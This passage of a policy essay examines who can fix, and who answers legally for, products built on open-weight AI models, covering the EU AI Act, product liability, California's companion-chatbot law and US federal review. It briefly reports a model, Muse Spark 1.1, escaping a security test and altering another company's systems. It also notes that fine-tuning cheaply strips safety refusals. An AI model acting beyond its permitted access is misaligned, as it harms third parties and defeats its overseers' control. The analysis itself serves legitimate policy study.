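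Trademarks work in a similar way. Apache 2.0 lets people use a model's weights but doesn't let them use the developer's name or logo, except to describe where the model came from. Meta could therefore object to a toy company that called its bear an official Meta product. The company could remove the Meta branding, keep the model and still say that the bear runs on Muse Glimmer.

The developer's own hosted service may be the most effective of these incentives. A product maker that uses it gets corrections automatically, and may pay for this even though the weights are free. But using the service also gives the developer back the power to change or withdraw the model.

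### Continuity for product makers

Many product makers don't want to give that power back. FoloToy's bear lost access to GPT-4o as soon as OpenAI suspended the company's account. A maker that runs downloaded weights can't lose its model that way. Its product would keep working even if the developer went bankrupt, lost interest in the model or quarreled with the maker.

When a company runs its own copy of a model, the model's behaviour also stays as it was during testing. A company might spend months checking how a companion responds to people who mention suicide, and those results remain valid only as long as the model and the software around it stay the same. If a host replaces the model overnight, even with one that is better on average, the company has to repeat the tests while its customers are using the new version. A company with its own copy can test the new version before switching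 to it.

The licence terms of a released model also stay the same, at least if the licence is permissive. A company that had built its product on GLM-5.2 could ignore the stricter licence of GLM-5.3 as long as it didn't move to the new model.

Product makers get all of this only if they keep the files and can run them. If a maker rents the model from a host, the host can retire it or change how it runs, though the maker can then look for another host or set up its own server. A maker that runs its own copy is also responsible for noticing faults, and nobody else will correct the model overnight, even when customers need that. This continuity protects makers from a developer's arbitrary decisions, but it also lets careless makers ignore a developer's justified objections.

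### Following a fix to a pair of glasses

Suppose a model in smart glasses sometimes misreads medicine labels, so that it reads "one tablet every 12 hours" aloud to the wearer as "one tablet every 2 hours". A pharmacist reports the mistake to the model's original developer, which confirms it and trains a corrected version.

If the developer hosts the model for its own glasses, as Meta does, it can act before the corrected version is ready. It can add an instruction to the system prompt not to read out doses, which applies to every pair of glasses from the next question on. If it keeps logs, it can search them for other wearers who asked about medicines and warn them. When the corrected weights have passed their tests, the developer installs them on its servers. Wearers don't have to do anything and may never know there was a fault. A developer may still choose to roll out a model gradually,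 as Meta did when it brought Muse Spark to its glasses country by country.

If another company makes the glasses and rents the same open-weight model from a hosting provider, the developer has to publish the corrected weights and announce them. The provider may replace the old version, offer both under different names or do nothing for a while. If it offers both, the glasses maker has to switch to the new one. Once the maker knows about the fault, it can also change its own system prompt without waiting for the developer or the provider. But the developer may not know that these glasses exist, so it can't be sure that its warning has reached the maker.

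The fix takes longest when the model runs on the wearer's phone or glasses. The maker downloads the corrected weights and repeats any fine-tuning it did on the old model. It then compresses the result to fit the device and tests it again, since compression might bring back trouble with small print. The update it sends to wearers is a 1.5-gigabyte file for a model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each, and some people will put off downloading it until they have a good connection. A new system prompt is only a few lines of text, so the maker should send that first.

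The share of wearers who get a fix shrinks at each step. If several brands of glasses use the model, the brands that adopt the fix have 60% of the wearers, and 80% of those wearers install it, then 48% (0.6 × 0.8) have the corrected version. The other 52% could still hear the wrong dose. Wearers who installed the model themselves would have no app maker to send them updates, so they would have to learn about the fault and replace the files on their own.

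The developer can check whether the glasses have been updated by buying a pair and showing them the same box of tablets. This is a better test than a fingerprint, which may not reliably distinguish two versions of one model. If the glasses repeat the old mistake, the developer can write to the maker, publish a warning or, if the licence gives it grounds, threaten to end the maker's permission to use the model. It can't install the fix itself. Product law determines whether a public authority can order the glasses off the market.

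The maker might also have gone out of business. Glasses that depend on its server would then stop answering, which would at least end the wrong doses. Glasses that run the model themselves would keep working for years with the fault uncorrected.

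## Who answers in law for a product built on released weights

A developer that can't correct its model in another company's glasses may still have legal duties concerning that model, and may have to pay if the glasses hurt someone. Who runs the weights determines what a developer can do about its model, but its duties depend mostly on regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, which authorities can enforce before a product has hurt anyone. Liability law determines what the developer pays, and usually matters only once an injured person sues.

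Legal questions about the same product can have different answers. Suppose a talking bear runs on a downloaded copy of Meta's free Muse Glimmer and tells a French child how to light a match, and the child gets burned. Meta couldn't change the bear. It would have some duties in the EU because it published the model there, but it probably wouldn't have to pay for the injury.

### What the EU requires of a model's provider

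The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is normally the company that develops the model and first supplies it in the EU under its own name, whether or not it charges. The European Commission bases its enforcement of these duties on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

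The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Uploading such a model to a public repository is enough to place it on the EU market. The developer that uploaded it is then the provider, not the repository. Alibaba can therefore be the provider of a Qwen model in Europe even if it has no customers there.

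The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market, such as Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duties began, so it doesn't get the extra time.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source release | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
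| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

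Open-source providers must still meet the two duties about training data because publishing weights reveals little about what a model learned from. The exemption removes the duty to provide documentation to product makers. That duty would help a toy company most, since the company would look in the documentation for a model's weaknesses. To qualify for the exemption, however, a developer must publish information about the model's capabilities and limitations. It's unclear how much detail would satisfy the Commission.

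Many open-weight models won't qualify, because the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free, as Apache 2.0 does. Llama 4's licence includes a condition that depends on a company's number of users, which the European Commission rules out. Kimi K3's separate agreements for large hosts would probably disqualify it too. A developer may still sell optional services alongside the free weights and verify who downloads the weights.

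The guidelines are less clear about use restrictions. In one passage, the Commission accepts hardly any restrictions beyond requirements to give credit and pass on the same terms. In another, it allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights. So a developer that banned the use of its model in toys for small children might keep the exemption.

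The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate other models. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token, so it would reach the threshold at about

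10²⁵ / (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 40 trillion tokens

of training text. If it is over the threshold, Meta has to assess the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents even though the weights are public. Meta can do the assessment before release, while it still has the only copy. Reporting incidents is harder, because Meta may never hear about something that happens in a product it doesn't run.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

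A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission reserves this for significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and uses computing as a rough test. If B is the computing that went into the original model and M the computing that went into the modification, the modifier normally becomes a provider when

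M > B / 3

Cursor's Composer 2 appears to be far above this threshold, which is a third of the computing used to train the base model. By Cursor's account, only about a quarter of Composer 2's total computing came from the Kimi base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base, or nine times the threshold.

That result probably holds even if some of Cursor's computing doesn't count as training. For a base model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing to generate trial answers, and Cursor may have included that in its three-quarters figure. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if more than eight-ninths of its computing were excluded.

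If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is therefore probably the provider of the modified model. Its duties, such as documenting the training and summarising the data used, would cover only its own changes and not Moonshot's work. Composer 2 might also count as a model with systemic risk, because the Commission includes the computing used to train the original weights. The total is four times the base model's, so it would exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations if the base model alone took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴.

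Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a company retraining all of a model's weights would need about a third as many tokens as the original developer used to reach it. The small EleutherAI models were trained on 550 billion tokens, a third of which is about 183 billion. Ibrahim and colleagues used 3,667 conversations, each twice, to make their models warmer. At 500 tokens per conversation, that is under 4 million tokens, or about one fifty-thousandth of the amount needed.

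In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The warm models made significantly more mistakes, and people can remove a model's refusals with very little computing. The Commission shifts duties to a modifier above the threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This seems to imply that developers of the most advanced models should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of safety tuning.

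If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The second figure is very low for a large base model, so a developer that keeps its computing secret could cause its customers to become providers sooner.

A product maker can also become a provider without changing the weights. The European Commission treats a company as a model's provider if it builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU when the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. A toy company in that position would need a summary of training content it has never seen, so it would probably have to choose another model. Meta's EU restriction on Llama 4 probably doesn't count as such an exclusion, because it limits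 who can build on the models, not where the resulting products are sold.

### What a recall could achieve

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce providers' duties with fines of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

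If the Commission ordered Z.AI to recall GLM-5.3, Z.AI could close its own service to Europeans, delete its files and ask hosts to stop serving the model. Hosts and repositories with European business would have good reason to cooperate, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

The order would also go to the wrong company for many products. The maker of a companion app that runs a lightly fine-tuned copy isn't the model's provider, so the Commission's powers over model providers don't cover it. The maker has duties under the Act as the provider of an AI system, but when different companies provide the model and the system, national authorities are mainly responsible for supervising the system. They can also act against dangerous consumer products under product-safety law. If the French authorities ordered the talking bear off the market, shops would have to stop selling it whichever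 model it used.

A model is much simpler to recall when the company that makes the product also runs the model. When Meta puts its own model in its own glasses, for example, the Commission's AI Office can supervise both, and Meta can carry out an order by changing what its servers run.

### Who pays under European product liability

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), its new product liability directive, is its main law on who pays for an injury. Complying with the AI Act doesn't settle that question. The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

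In the directive's preamble, the European Union counts software as a product, whether it is stored on a device or supplied over the internet, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. Information alone isn't a product, so a developer might argue that a file of weights is only data. That argument looks weaker once the weights are running in a toy and producing its answers, but courts haven't settled the question.

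A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Parents can expect a children's toy bear not to explain how to light matches, so a bear that did would probably be defective, even if the same answer were fine in a chatbot for adults. Damage includes physical injury. It also includes medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for companion apps.

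Under the directive, a manufacturer has control when it integrates a component or modifies the product, or agrees to somebody else doing so. It also has control as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through another company. The toy company has both kinds of control over the bear because it chose the model and can change the model or the system prompt after the sale. It therefore can't escape liability by showing that a software fault appeared after the sale. If the company is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer.

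The original developer may be liable as the maker of a component. According to the European Parliament's summary of the rule, the product's manufacturer must have had control over the component's integration, and the component must have caused the product's defect. The toy company's decision to use Muse Glimmer satisfies the first condition, even if Meta never knew about it. heise online's *Software providers beware* notes that the component's maker is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, even without a contract with the injured person.

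Meta could give two main answers. The first is that Glimmer is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which the directive excludes. A university that publishes a research model fits that description well. Meta has commercial reasons for releasing models, but it charges nothing for Glimmer's weights. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, so a repository's download form might matter. heise online describes the scope of the exclusion as disputed. Even if the exclusion protected Meta, it wouldn't protect the toy company, which sells the bear.

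Meta could also argue that Glimmer wasn't defective. A general-purpose model can reasonably explain how to light a match, and the toy company chose to give that model to small children without a suitable filter. This defence seems better to me than the first.

It wouldn't work as well for the smart glasses that misread medicine labels. A model of that kind is supposed to read text correctly in any product, so the component itself may be defective. The developer might reply that it had published a correction. It is uncertain whether publishing new weights that someone else must install gives the developer control over updates, because the directive's definition refers to the ability to supply an update.

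Fine-tuning complicates the claim further, because a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it becomes a manufacturer of the modified product. The directive has no one-third threshold. The test is mainly whether the change affects the product's purpose or performance and creates or increases a risk, so fine-tuning on a few thousand examples could be enough. A companion company could therefore be liable as the manufacturer of a modified model without being its provider under the AI Act.

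The directive also leaves room for the injured person to bring national claims based on contract or fault, as the European Union explains in the preamble. For instance, someone might accuse a developer of negligence for hiding a dangerous result found in its own tests.

A product maker that has to pay may find it hard to recover the money. Cooley warns that companies that run open-weight models themselves may have no indemnity from a provider for harmful or inaccurate outputs, while a managed host may offer some contractual protection. A toy company that runs the model itself to save on hosting could therefore bear a risk that a managed host might have shared.

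### California's rules for companion chatbots

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, signed in October 2025, places duties on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion-chatbot platform available to a user in the state. A model's original developer has no duties under the law merely because an operator downloaded the model, but a developer such as Meta would become an operator if it offered a companion chatbot itself.

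As signed, the law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm, including by referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

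An operator can do these things with a system prompt, a filter or a timer, whatever model it uses. The law also excludes some voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship with the user. It would probably cover a toy bear that remembers a child and talks like a friend, but probably not glasses that only read labels.

### The dispute over federal review

In Washington, the 2026 debate was about duties before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of advanced models' hacking abilities. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that agencies would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers would then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars any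 reading that would authorize mandatory licensing, according to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026).

Some critics consider the review voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points out that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that cut off public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. OpenAI later limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

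The administration showed companies its framework on 4 August but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defined a covered model as closed-source, so open-weight models were exempt. Similarly, the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule controlled certain closed weights but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes.

The exemption quickly became uncertain. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering including open-weight models. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), WIRED then reported that the White House planned to include them once they matched the best closed models. The Russian article *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026) adds that the change was expected within months, but that there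 was still no revised text or public threshold.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that ordinary use of a model creates foreseeable risks, so its developer should have to reduce them whether or not it publishes the weights. He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test through a tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the same scrutiny just because Meta planned to publish its weights.

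A government review of an open model could be useful even though people can remove the model's safeguards and criminals may use a different version from the one tested. The review can also measure what the model is able to do without its safeguards. Many product makers don't deliberately remove them, and these makers would benefit from knowing that someone had tested the version they downloaded. MacCarthy responds to the objection about removed safeguards by arguing that people can get round a closed model's safeguards too, for example by fine-tuning it. This is only a partial answer, because a closed model's host can notice such tampering and close the account.

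Another objection is that a ban on a model that failed its review would be unenforceable. MacCarthy points out that American law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, so ordinary businesses would find a banned model unattractive and harder to obtain. This argument is more persuasive for large models than for small ones that run on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that companies outside the US remain a problem and hopes for an agreement with China. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thinks a framework based on voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

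The Center for American Progress is more worried about the government's power over releases. It wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts a model, including an open-weight one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading AI companies antitrust protection to cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly publish capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations.

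The promised change had not led to a public rule by mid-October. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not indicated when it would publish the framework. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covered as an unanswered question.

Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and several other companies signed a separate White House accord in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA mentions no special terms for open-weight models. The accord might improve how these companies test a model before publishing it, but it is voluntary and doesn't bind whoever downloads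 the weights.

None of this would have done much about FoloToy's bear, since the federal review tests for hacking ability. Consumer protection is more relevant. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating leading AI companies over possible deceptive practices and risks to consumers. A White House task force is also considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. For now, whether a model's developer has to compensate an injured American depends mostly on state law.

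### Whether responsibility should follow control

California's law, and much of the European liability directive, fit the principle that whoever controls a risk should answer for it. It seems unfair to punish a developer for a toy it didn't know about and couldn't stop. Making the toy company pay also gives it a reason to add a filter, choose another model or sell only to adults, which it is best placed to do. If developers had to pay for harm caused by every product built on their weights, many would stop publishing them, and careless product makers would have their damages paid by someone else.

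Developers choose how much control to keep. Suppose two companies train equally capable models and test them equally badly. One hosts its model and has to deal with every customer's abuse of it. The other publishes the weights and truthfully says that it can no longer do anything. A liability rule based only on present control would reward the second company for making a fault harder to correct.

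The American framework shown to companies in August exempted models because their weights were public. In the EU, a developer can pass a provider's duties to a product maker by clearly excluding the European market. Under the liability directive, a manufacturer that can't supply updates faces less liability for faults that appear after the sale.

A better version of the principle would hold each party responsible for the decisions it controlled when they were made. The original developer controls the training data, the safety tuning, the tests and the decision to publish, so it should answer for those, even if somebody else later controls the model. The product maker should answer for putting the model in a toy, for the system prompt and filters, and for ignoring a correction. The AI Act partly follows this approach, since a developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk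 must still assess that risk.

The hardest cases involve changes that a developer could foresee but couldn't prevent. Since fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals, the law could reasonably require developers to test for this and warn product makers about the results. Deliberate removal of safeguards is just as foreseeable, but holding developers liable for everything criminals then do might amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. People who think those models are too dangerous to publish should argue for a ban openly rather than introduce it through liability law.

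Even a good division of responsibility may leave an injured person without compensation. If the toy company is bankrupt and the importer has disappeared, the original developer may be the only company in the chain with enough money to pay, even though it had the least control over the toy bear. A court that assigned liability strictly by control would leave the family to pay for the injury.
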